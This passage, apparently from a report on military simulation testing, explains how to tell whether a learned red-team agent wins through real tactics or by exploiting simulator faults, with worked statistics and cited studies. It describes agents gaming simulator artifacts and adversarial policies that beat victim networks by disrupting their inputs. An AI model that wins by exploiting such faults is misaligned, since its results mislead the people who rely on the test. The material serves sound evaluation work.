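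Worst-case training can also let one bad simulator determine the result. Suppose tactic A wins 70%, 70% and 8% in three simulators, while tactic B wins 40%, 40% and 10%. The third simulator is the least realistic. It makes red's boats far too slow, so no tactic does well there. The worst-case rule still favors B, because B's lowest win rate is two percentage points higher than A's. Developers can instead measure how far each tactic falls short of the best result in each simulator, and choose the tactic whose largest shortfall is smallest. A falls short by at most 2 points and B by up to 30, so they would choose A.

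### Scoring the chance that a tactic will transfer

The methods so far use only simulations. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which also uses a small number of real trials to estimate where the simulation can be trusted. From these trials, developers can estimate a transferability function, which takes a short description of a solution and scores how well the simulator is likely to match reality for it. They can then search for solutions that do well on both simulated reward and transferability.

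For the harbour, the developers might describe each strategy by its speed near obstacles, its distance behind the ferry and the number of boats that must coordinate. They would then try a dozen varied strategies with real boats and fit a scoring function to the results. Suppose the boom dash wins 90% of simulated runs but scores 0.05, while the decoy wins 60% and scores 0.8. If the score is the probability that a simulated win would also occur at sea, and simulated losses would remain losses, the developers can calculate expected real win rates of 4.5% and 48% without knowing that the collision checks are at fault.

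However, the score also comes from a fitted model, and training can exploit that model's errors just as it exploits the simulator's. Developers can limit this by testing the current highest-scoring strategies on the water and refitting the model with the results. If a new strategy is unlike the dozen already tried, its score is little more than a guess, so developers should record how uncertain each score is and not discard a tactic just because it is unfamiliar.

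Real trials with boats are expensive, so it matters how much a few of them can add to simulated data. *Physical AI* describes a robot-pushing study that measured the reverse, how much simulated data adds to real data. The simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. Improving the simulator's physics helped more than improving its images. The best policies could also distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, so a policy can work well in reality without treating the two as the same.

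### Rewarding likely failures over unlikely ones

Some simulated failures depend on a very unlikely series of chance events. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation safety, searches for the most likely way in which a system could fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train an agent that chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the movements of other aircraft. Its reward is

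- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the system was from failing;
- log p(x | s) at each earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance x in state s.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so a more likely sequence scores higher. For example, a failure that needs three gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores 3 × log(0.1), or −6.9. A failure that needs a single gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2, so it ranks lower. The bonus is large enough that any failure scores higher than no failure, so the method still reports an absurd failure if it finds no other.

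Lee and colleagues used a search to test a prototype of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of an impending collision. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time as the search found none.

Some of these failures came more from the simulation than from ACAS X. In several, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues judged such manoeuvres "even more rare than our model predicts". The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that would have made pilots more careful. But with a third aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting instructions and failed to separate vertically. The ACAS X developers recognised this as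 a real problem and were already working on it.

The probabilities in the two-aircraft study came from radar records of ordinary flights. An enemy may choose a manoeuvre because it is unusual, so a military tester should not apply the likelihood term to red's decisions. The tester should apply it to events that red doesn't control, such as gusts, sensor errors and whether a missile hits. The term would then penalise a tactic that works only with extreme luck, but it would not penalise jumping the boom, which takes no luck.

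A variant of the method searches for encounters in which one system fails and another succeeds. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best results from each. They found 28 near-collisions that ACAS X allowed and its predecessor, TCAS, avoided, and 39 the other way round. The variant could be useful for comparing two versions of blue, since the search earns no bonus from a simulator fault that defeats both versions, though it would still earn one from a fault that affects only the new version's sensor.

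Later work applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the tree search used for earlier aircraft tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method found more failures, and likelier ones, than the baseline methods. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ship systems whose internal workings the tester can't inspect. "Likelier" here means more probable according to the simulation, whose probabilities may be wrong.

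### Penalising departures from human behaviour

Developers can also reward red for fighting roughly as people do. They first build a reference policy, usually by training a network to copy recorded human decisions, and then subtract a penalty that grows as red departs from it. For a single decision, red maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where π(a) is red's probability of choosing action a, Q(a) is the action's value in the simulator, τ(a) is its probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, without β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The best policy is

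π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a) / β ).

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses a penalty of this kind in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Agents trained only to imitate people played worse than those people in chess, Go and Diplomacy. The penalty lets an agent improve on the human play it imitates while staying fairly close to it.

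To see what the penalty does, suppose red chooses between two tactics. People use the unusual one 1% of the time, and it always wins in the simulator, so its value is 1.0. They use the usual one 99% of the time, and its value is 0.6. The odds of red choosing the unusual tactic are

(0.01 / 0.99) × exp(0.4 / β).

Red chooses it about 7% of the time when β is 0.2, 36% when β is 0.1, and 97% when β is 0.05.

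The calculation uses only the tactic's value in the simulator and how often people use it. A β of 0.2 therefore suppresses the unusual tactic equally whether it exploits an artifact or a real weakness in blue. In the second case, red would win about 63% of its runs, while a real enemy who discovered the tactic could win every time. The suppression is stronger for rarer tactics. If people use the unusual tactic once in a million decisions, red chooses it only about 2% of the time at a β of 0.1, even if it always wins and the usual tactic always loses. If the reference gives an action zero probability, red will never choose it.

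The form of the penalty matters as much as its strength. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reverses the two policies in the KL divergence, and so does *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). The reversed penalty mainly punishes red for neglecting what people do, and is more tolerant of new behaviour. In the two-tactic example it gives quite different results:

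| β | Unusual tactic, original penalty | Unusual tactic, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 88% |

A developer who copies a penalty strength from a published study therefore also has to check which form the study used.

The 2026 driving study trained its agents for 20 billion steps of self-play and applied the penalty in the situations they reached, not just those in the human recordings. Doing the same for a red agent is sensible, but it depends on how the reference policy behaves in situations where it has no human examples, and a learned opponent may spend much of its time in them. Military recordings are also scarcer than driving data. If blue officers supplied them by playing red, the penalty would push red towards blue's idea of the enemy. A reference policy written from doctrine would bring back the dispute over doctrine and capability.

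A mild penalty may still help red discover more tactics. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that AlphaStar's developers used one during training to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Without any penalty, an agent can settle on the first exploit it finds and stop trying tactics a human opponent would use.

### Choosing a method for each fault

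| Problem | Method to try first | What it can miss or hide |
|---|---|---|
| A known error with a known correction, such as the boom | Repair and retrain | Errors nobody has noticed |
| A feature with an uncertain value, such as the ferry's wake | Vary it between runs | A real tactic that works only at some values |
| A modelling choice on which independent simulators differ | Train for the worst case | Errors the simulators share |
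| An unidentified error, where real trials are affordable | Score transferability | Tactics unlike any in the trials |
| Success that depends on freak chance events | Reward likely failures | Errors that need no luck |
| Implausible behaviour, where good human records exist | Penalise departures from them | Real surprises |

Developers should fix an information leak by removing the leaked input rather than by using any of these methods. Adding random errors to the input would only make the leak less precise.

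Developers can combine these methods, but they should not penalise every red agent. In the harbour, they could repair the boom, vary the wake, and then train some agents with a penalty and others without one. The penalised agents would show how blue copes with fairly conventional attacks. Any tactic that only the unpenalised agents use could be a simulator artifact or the most important discovery of the test. The developers should save those runs, with their random seeds and simulator settings, so that a tester can replay them.

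## Testing a winning strategy for dependence on the simulator

A red agent that has trained under all these precautions may still win only because of the simulator. The tester can check this by changing one thing in the simulation at a time and seeing whether red still wins. The quickest changes should come first, since finding a fault in an afternoon of replays can save weeks of work with a second simulator. The tester should also freeze red's policy, except where a check requires retraining, because an agent that keeps learning could adapt to the change and hide its effect. The harbour examples below are still invented.

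### Replaying and grouping the wins

The tester starts by replaying the recorded wins and sorting them by how red won. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) do something similar when testing self-driving software. They sort simulated roads into a grid by the number and sharpness of their bends, then record the share of failures in each cell, so that they don't mistake repeated failures from one weakness for separate weaknesses. In the harbour, the tester might sort wins by red's route and by where the patrol boat was heading when red got past.

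Sorting also reduces the number of replays a tester has to watch. A tester who picks wins at random has to watch 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a trick that accounts for one win in ten. If the software has grouped the wins that use that trick, two or three replays from the group are enough.

The usefulness of the groups depends on the features used to form them. Sorting by starting position, for example, could put boom jumps and decoy attacks in the same group. If the replay shows only the boats' true positions, viewers cannot tell that red reacted to a vessel it should not have detected, so the display should also include what red observed at each step. Even then, an ordinary-looking replay is weak evidence that a win is sound.

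### Flagging impossible events

Software can check every run, including those nobody watches, for events that break known limits. A two-tonne boat moving at 20 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 2,000 × 20² = 400,000 joules.

If a boat's 150-kilowatt engine needs at least 2.7 seconds to supply the energy to go from rest to 20 metres per second, but the log shows the boat reaching that speed in one second, the simulation contains an error. Similar checks can catch boats that pass through solid objects, jump between positions or fire more ammunition than they carry.

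A flag doesn't show that red needed the impossible event to win. A boat might pass through the corner of a jetty early in a run it would have won anyway. The tester can check whether the event affected the outcome by correcting the boat's position at that moment and letting the run continue.

The absence of flags shows only that red stayed within the limits on the list. The simulated wake could hide a boat far too well without violating the conservation of energy, and an information leak breaks no physical law. Driving simulators also produce errors that are hard to flag. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran identical tests repeatedly. In one run, a car that had previously driven normally left the road for no apparent reason, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building. In another test, the car avoided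 a cyclist on one run and hit the cyclist on the next, and both runs looked realistic. A filter for strange behaviour might catch the crash into the building but would probably miss the collision with the cyclist.

### Changing the random seed

Before trying new random seeds, the tester should rerun some engagements with the old ones. The results should be identical but often aren't. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that several widely used simulators vary significantly from run to run. The variation can come from the physics calculations, image rendering, or parallel processes that finish in a different order. It can also come from the system under test. In one of the paper's cases, the simulator is fully repeatable, but the lift-control software being tested uses a randomised search.

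Amini and colleagues measured how often this changes a verdict in five test set-ups, with different driving software in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others, depending on the set-up and the safety requirement. The rate exceeded 6% on at least one requirement in four of the five set-ups. The lowest rate came from a set-up that tested only whether the car stayed in its lane.

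Other researchers report rates within that range. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that gave inconsistent results. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that a third of the driving scenarios it ran in CARLA were potentially inconsistent, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). These rates are hard to compare, partly because they depend on the number of reruns. A test that fails 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of both passing and failing in two runs, and a 40% chance in ten.

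The tester needs this rate as a baseline for every later check. If 12 outcomes in 100 change when nothing else does, 12 changes in 100 after an adjustment to the radar are no evidence that the radar matters. Discarding the unstable engagements would be a mistake, because they may be the closely balanced ones in which blue most needs testing.

The tester can then switch to new seeds. If red won 60% of runs with the old seeds but wins only 35% with new ones, it has probably memorised particular sequences of chance events, or the tester chose a strategy that had been lucky. If red still wins 60%, luck is an unlikely explanation, but jumping the boom would pass this check too. If a scenario file sets the ferry's departure time, the ferry will also leave at the same second in every run, even with new seeds, and red can still depend on it.

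Reruns can also exaggerate red's success if the tester keeps only red's best result. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches for driving failures, one that ran each test once and another that ran each test several times and kept the car's worst result. The search with repeated runs found between 12 and 888 more failures. This helps find weaknesses, but a win rate calculated from red's best reruns would credit its strategy with wins that were due to luck.

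### Halving the time step

A smaller time step reduces many of the simulator's arithmetic errors. Suppose a boat accelerates from rest at 4 metres per second squared for 5 seconds. It should travel ½ × 4 × 5², or 50 metres. Euler's method, which Sims's simulator used, gives 40 metres with one-second steps, 45 with half-second steps and 47.5 with quarter-second steps. Halving the step halves the error. If red's win rate changes as the step shrinks, the tester should keep halving the step until the win rate stops changing, and ignore the results from the coarser steps.

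An unchanged win rate suggests that the tactic doesn't exploit the time step, provided the tester has changed the relevant one. The harbour simulator might move its boats 50 times a second but check for collisions only once a second. The boom trick would then still work after the tester halved the movement step, because it depends on the interval between collision checks.

Halving the time step can also change parts of the simulation unrelated to its arithmetic. If the radar has a 10% chance of detecting a boat at each step, doubling the number of steps raises the chance over the original interval to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Red may then start losing because the radar has improved. To keep the chance over the original interval at 10%, the tester has to set the chance per half-step to 1 − √0.9, or about 5.1%. Red should also keep choosing actions at the original interval, or it will be able to act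 more often.

### Varying uncertain parameters

Next, the tester varies the values that nobody knows precisely, such as the strength of the ferry's wake. If the ferry tactic wins 70% of runs with a strong wake and 10% with a weak one, it depends on the wake. That doesn't make the tactic an artifact, since real tactics also depend on conditions.

A frozen policy can fail at a new parameter value just because its timing was tuned to the old one. If the tester makes red's boats 10% slower, they may reach a gap just after it has closed. A real crew with slower boats would set off earlier. Before concluding that the tactic needs fast boats, the tester should adjust its timing or retrain red at the lower speed.

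Changing one parameter at a time can miss failures that depend on a combination. The ferry tactic might fail only when the wake is weak and the radar is better than expected, so changing either one alone would not reveal the failure. Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 combinations. A tester who can't run them all can run a random sample, plus every combination of the three or four parameters that seem most important.

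Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 parameters have no effect and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The tester should therefore repeat any apparent effect with fresh seeds. Even if no parameter matters, the strategy may still depend on an error that the parameters can't represent, such as the absence of waves from the radar model.

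### Removing one source of information

To find out what red relies on, the tester can remove one of its inputs or replace it with what a real sensor would supply. Suppose the navy has repaired the boom and trained a new red agent, but the interface gives this agent the patrol boat's exact position by mistake. Red wins 62 of 100 runs. When the tester replaces the exact positions with realistic radar tracks, red wins 24 of 100. For independent sets of runs, the 95% interval for the fall is

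0.38 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100) = 0.38 ± 0.13,

or about 25 to 51 percentage points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall.

But the fall alone doesn't prove that red's tactic relied on the leak. Red's network had never received a track that jumped, arrived late or disappeared, and unfamiliar input can make a trained network perform badly even when it still contains everything the task requires. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, encountered this with a driving network called TCP. The pre-trained version failed consistently in their three simulators, so they retrained it on data from all three. Red might likewise have learned a decoy attack that would work with rough positions, yet steer badly when given them.

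Two controls help separate these explanations. The tester can train a new red agent on realistic tracks from the start. The tester can also run a scripted red agent with both kinds of input, since it has no neural network that a change of input could disrupt.

| Red agent | Wins with exact positions | Wins with realistic tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on exact positions | 62 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
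| Learned, trained on realistic tracks | not tested | 41 of 100 |
| Scripted | 300 of 1,000 | 220 of 1,000 |

The retrained agent wins 17 more runs than the original agent did with tracks, so that part of the 38-point fall probably came from the original agent's lack of practice with them. The other 21 points (95% interval about 7 to 35) are a rough estimate of how much exact positions help a trained attacker. This estimate may be too high, because learning from noisy tracks is harder and the new agent may need more training. The interval also leaves out variation between training sessions, so the tester should train several agents.

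The scripted agent's win rate falls by 8 points, from 30% to 22%, with an interval of about 4 to 12 points. Poorer information therefore hurts even an attacker that unfamiliar input can't confuse. If the script had stopped winning altogether, the tester would have reason to suspect a bug in the track software, such as swapping north and east. Exact positions could be worth more than 8 points to another attacker, because a simple script may make little use of precision.

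The 41% figure is better evidence about an enemy with ordinary radar than 62% or 24%. The tester still has to replay the retrained agent's wins, because the agent may have learned a different tactic. If it wins mostly with the decoy, the decoy doesn't need exact positions.

An unchanged win rate can be misleading if red gets the same information from more than one input. In the earlier example with radar decoys, red could identify the patrol boat by its contact number or by its place in the list. Removing only one of these clues would leave red's win rate unchanged, because red could use the other. The tester should therefore also remove related inputs together.

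### Replacing the blue system

Some wins depend on a particular opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this in simulated contests between robots. The opponents, called victims, were existing networks trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary could play against the victim any number of times but had no access to the victim's network.

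In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which observed the positions of its opponent's joints, fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the adversary's posture was causing the falls. They replaced the adversary's real position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position, which kept the input within the range the runner's network was trained on. Although the runner could no longer respond to what its opponent was doing, it won 99% of games against the adversary. The same change raised a normal blocker's win rate against the runner from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by disrupting the runner's network,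 not by blocking the runner's path.

Opponents that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of these games, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat this runner. The trained adversary had learned particular postures that disrupted the runner. In simulated sumo, where falling over loses the match, an adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but adversaries won only 62% and 45% of matches against two other victims.

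A win that exploits a weakness in the opponent's network could survive new seeds, a smaller time step, different friction and another physics engine. Replacing the network can expose the weakness. In the harbour example, the tester could run the same red policy against an older version of the patrol boat's software, a separately trained version, a scripted patrol boat, and one with its engine off. If red beats only the current software, its wins probably depend on a weakness specific to that software.

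The designers need to know about this weakness if the simulated patrol boat runs the software that will go to sea. If it runs a simplified version, the real boat may not have the weakness. Even if the software is the same, the real boat's sensors might not produce the input that confused it in simulation. The runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiment received exact joint positions, which a camera could only estimate.

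A win against every version of blue is harder to interpret. The decoy might be a good tactic against any patrol boat, but the boom jump would get past the boom whichever software the patrol boat was running, even with its engine off. Replacements trained in similar ways can also share a weakness. A poor replacement will lose to almost anything, so the tester should first check that each replacement can beat ordinary opponents.

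Blue's developers may respond by retraining it against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, and the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. One retrained runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Another, trained against both opponents, lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had. The new adversaries lay flat and tripped the runner instead of confusing it, and they also beat the original runner. A retrained blue therefore needs to be tested against a newly trained red, as a repaired simulator does.

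### Rerunning in a second simulator

The most laborious of these checks is to rerun the strategy in a simulator built by somebody else. Engineers have to connect red and blue to it, match the units and coordinates, and recreate the scenario. The driving studies show how much the results can change even when engineers do this carefully.

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, software that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In the test scene, one car drove along a straight street and one pedestrian crossed from the right. In each simulator, an evolutionary search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. After 40 searches of 150 minutes, each simulator had produced 400 collisions or near misses. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the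 PreScan cases (57%) and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC cases (59%), which looks like close agreement.

The simulators' results diverged when Borg and colleagues ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Only 78 of the 229 failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that didn't recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45 they still did, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues point to differences in how the simulators modelled movement and sensors. Only a car speed of 72 kilometres per hour or more consistently predicted failure.

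A tester should therefore compare each strategy's results across simulators, as well as overall win rates. Red could win 60% of the time in both harbour simulators by jumping the boom in one and using the decoy in the other. A strategy may also fail in the second simulator because that simulator is wrong. PreScan and Pro-SiVIC gave different results for 151 of PreScan's failures, but the comparison can't show which simulator was right.

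Biagiola and colleagues tried to get better predictions by combining simulators. They ran three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions, in BeamNG and Udacity, another simulator. For each type of road, they multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, then compared the products with results from a third simulator that models a real 1:16-scale car. In four of six cases, the combination predicted failures in the third simulator better than either BeamNG or Udacity alone. In one of the remaining cases, the correlation was 0.70 for the combination and 0.73 for BeamNG alone. They used the third simulator as a substitute for reality, so the study doesn't show how well the combination predicts failures of a physical car.

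Like worst-case training, multiplying the rates can let one poor simulator rule out a good tactic. For example, if the second simulator has no ferry wakes, the ferry tactic could score zero however well it works at sea.

Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures in two simulators at once and then checked them in a third. They called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators, and did not drive the roads with a real car. On average, 70% of the failures from this joint search were valid, compared with 65% when they searched in two simulators separately and combined the results, and 47% when they searched in only one. The best pair of simulators depended on the driving network. When they searched with BeamNG and Donkey, the simulator of the scale car, 99% of the failures were valid for one network but only 25% for another.

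### When simulators share an error

Agreement is strong evidence only if an artifact would be unlikely to appear in both simulators. Suppose a tester initially thinks a winning tactic is equally likely to be real or an artifact. A real tactic would also win in the second simulator 90% of the time. If the simulators are independent, an artifact would do so only 10% of the time. After a win in both, the probability that the tactic is real is

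0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

Now suppose that 70% of possible artifacts come from components that the simulators share, such as the same radar tables, and always appear in both. The other 30% still carry over 10% of the time. An artifact then wins in the second simulator with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 73%, and the probability that the tactic is real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.73) = 55%.

The second simulator has barely changed the tester's opinion. A failure there would have been more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 27%.

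Omissions that two simulators share are harder to notice than shared tables. Both development teams might have left out false radar contacts to save time. The tester should list the source of each important model and the effects that neither simulator includes. If the two programs allow it, the tester can also swap components between them one at a time. If the ferry tactic stops working when the first simulator uses the second's wake model, the disagreement comes from the wake models, and measurements at sea can show which is more accurate.

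### Training in a fast simulator and checking in a detailed one

A detailed simulator may be too slow for the millions of runs that training requires but fast enough to check a few finished strategies. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a Norwegian system designed to let agents move from a fast simulator to a more detailed one. Its fast air-combat simulator leaves out gravity and air pressure and imitates an aircraft's limits by capping its acceleration and rate of turn. Because the system follows a standard for connecting military simulations, developers can replace this simulator with a more detailed one. They can also choose whether an agent receives ground truth or what its own aircraft perceives, which would make the information check easier. But in the published experiment, an agent learned only to fly in formation at a constant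 altitude in the fast simulator, so the experiment doesn't show whether a combat tactic learned there would still work in a more detailed one.

Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes how Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used a fast simulator to prepare for training in a slower one. Developers wanted to train an infantry unit to find its way through a maze of buildings and fences in JCATS, the laboratory's conflict simulator. They first built a rough copy of the maze on a 20-by-20 grid that ran 300 times faster, and used it to choose the agent's observations and rewards. They then trained the agent in JCATS itself for 136 million steps over ten days. Training in JCATS avoids the transfer problem but needs a lot of computing, in this case 256 copies of the simulator running at once.

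Checking a frozen policy in the detailed simulator takes much less computing time than training it. If the detailed simulator is 300 times slower, 100 runs in it take as long as 30,000 fast runs, or 3% of a million-run training session. When a policy fails the check, the tester should find out whether the tactic failed or only the steering did. Controller settings alone can decide the result, as they did for the F-22 in BVR Sim. In the harbour example, the tester could give the detailed simulator's autopilot the routes and timing of the decoy attack. If the attack then works, red needs retraining in the detailed simulator, but blue may still be vulnerable to the decoy.

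The tester should also run some of red's less successful strategies in the detailed simulator. If the fast simulator doesn't model waves, for example, it can't reward red for hiding a small boat among them, so a check limited to the top-scoring strategies would miss that approach.

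## Having experts judge and people reproduce the strategy

A strategy that still wins in a second simulator may depend on reactions or coordination that no real crew could manage. Software can check a strategy only against limits that somebody has already written down. People who have operated similar equipment or studied the adversary can notice other problems, and they can also try to carry out the strategy themselves. An attempt is better evidence than an opinion but takes longer, so it makes sense to ask a panel of experts first, then have people try the strategies that the panel finds plausible or can't agree on.

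### What reviewers can judge

In face validation, experts watch a simulation and judge whether its behaviour seems right. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on simulated opponents for fighter pilots, lists it among the informal methods because it relies on subjective judgement. Mathematical proof is more reliable but very hard to apply to a complex model of behaviour. Engineers can compare a simulated missile with flight measurements, but they have no adequate measure of how far a simulated pilot's decisions are from a real pilot's. Toubman takes this point from Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2005), who also wrote that such models have too many interacting variables for anyone to check every situation.

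Experienced reviewers can judge whether a small boat could hold its speed in rough water or whether a crew would have time to pass on a sighting, but they can't judge what the recording doesn't show. In the invented harbour example, red times its dashes by the camera's exact bearing, which would look like good timing on a replay. A simulated radar that loses small boats too easily would also look ordinary.

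Reviewers can also reject tactics that are possible. A reviewer who says "No pilot would do that" may mean that the aircraft can't perform the manoeuvre, that a pilot couldn't react fast enough, that training rules forbid it, or that the reviewer has never seen it. Only the first two make the tactic impossible. Many American pilots could have raised this objection to the head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which their training rules prohibit. The objection is also weak if the adversary's aircraft has no crew, because uncrewed combat aircraft don't have to behave like people, as Gorton and colleagues point out.

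The panel should therefore rate feasibility and familiarity separately. The harbour tactics in this table are invented:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Luring the patrol boat away with a decoy | Approaching in the ferry's wake |
| Infeasible | Attacking from two sides, timed to a hundredth of a second | Driving through the boom |

Experts who gave a single rating for "realism" would probably put both the ferry approach and the boom jump at the bottom of the scale. They could also accept the two-sided attack, because the plan is familiar and only the timing is impossible.

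### Setting up the panel

The panel needs people with different knowledge. An intelligence analyst may know which radios the adversary's boats carry, while a former boat commander knows how long a crew takes to use them. No reviewer should have helped build red or blue. Each should record a rating and the reason for it before any discussion, so that they don't defer to the most senior officer.

The recordings should not reveal which opponent was learned. The tester can mix learned, scripted and human-controlled opponents, show them all in the same format, and remove file names and scores that would identify them. Like the tester's own replays, the recordings should include what red observed.

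It also helps to give the panel some strategies that the tester already knows are feasible and some that the tester knows depend on a leak. Suppose the panel calls 90% of the feasible ones feasible, but also 60% of those that depend on a leak. If the tester thinks a new strategy is equally likely to be either, the panel's approval raises the probability that it is feasible from 50% to only 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)).

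A high rate of agreement between reviewers can be misleading, because people who call almost everything feasible will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 90% of strategies feasible and agree on 84% of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so κ is only 0.11. The tester should then read their reasons, since the analyst may be right about the radio and the commander wrong, and averaging their ratings would hide that.

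### Dutch instructors and machine-generated opponents

Toubman, who later joined NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, used a panel to test whether machine-generated opponents were good enough for pilot training. His baseline was four models hand-written by professionals, each controlling a team of four red aircraft. He generated four counterparts with dynamic scripting, a learning method that selects from a set of written rules and gives more weight to those that lead to wins. The rules came from the professionals' models, plus variants such as a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction. Each red team trained for 40 fights against one blue formation and 40 against another.

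In early trials, a red aircraft sometimes alternated between attacking one blue aircraft and evading another. Toubman thought this might be quite effective in automated simulations, but it was so unlike how a human pilot would fly that he changed the algorithm to prevent it. The change was reasonable for a training simulator, but in a weapons test it would have removed a possibly effective tactic before any reviewer had seen it.

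Sixteen serving F-16 pilots, plus a former pilot who stood in for one of them, flew against the models in teams of four. Five weapons instructors then rated recordings of the cockpit displays and radio conversations. Neither the pilots nor the instructors knew which models were machine-generated. Each instructor watched ten recordings and rated nine statements from 1 to 5. Four statements were about how much red challenged blue, two were about red's awareness of the situation, two were about red's realism, and one was about whether red tested blue's skills overall. Toubman and four former instructor pilots had tried to find an observable example for each level of the scale but couldn't find satisfactory ones, so the weapons instructors had to apply their own standards.

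An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of ratings are alike, because it may miss a difference simply for lack of data. Toubman instead used two one-sided tests, which start by assuming that the mean ratings differ by at least a margin δ and look for evidence that

−δ < μ_A − μ_B < δ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the two means. The ratings passed this test on six of the nine statements, including both on realism. On two others the learned models scored significantly higher. They came close enough to be a tactical concern more often (3.92 against 3.18) and responded more often to the zone that blue's missiles could reach (3.33 against 2.75). The ninth result was undecided.

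The thesis concludes that the learned models are valid for training "to a moderate extent". In an interview with Militaire Spectator, Toubman described them more strongly, as "at least as good as the handwritten ones". The two significant differences support that for how demanding the opponents were, but the margin makes the six equivalent results weaker than they look. It was

δ = 4.58 s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number per group, about 26. The standard error of the difference between two means is about s√(2/n), so the margin is always about 3.2 standard errors. With this many ratings, the test declares equivalence whenever the observed difference is below roughly 1.6 standard errors, however many points that represents. If s is 0.9, a difference of 0.3 points passes as equivalent with 26 ratings per group and is a significant difference with 104.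 A military tester should choose the margin in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter.

The intraclass correlation between the instructors was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Toubman calls this level of agreement moderate. That figure is for the average of five instructors. The same data imply only about 0.27 for a single instructor, so a tester who consults one expert gets a very noisy opinion.

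The handwritten baseline also limits what we can conclude from the study about realism. Equivalence means that the learned opponents resembled the scripts, but it doesn't show that either resembled a real enemy. Both averaged about 3 for intelligent behaviour, meaning that the instructors saw it "sometimes". Recordings of people flying the red aircraft would have been a better baseline.

The instructors' comments are useful for designing other panels. Some said they could not judge whether red's flying was physically realistic, and the statement about this received the fewest ratings. Automatic checks are better suited to that question. One instructor found several learned manoeuvres interesting but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. Toubman suggests that developers might filter such manoeuvres out. A tester can instead block the manoeuvre and rerun the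 fights. If red then wins less often, the manoeuvre had an advantage that the instructor missed.

### The pass attack on KataGo

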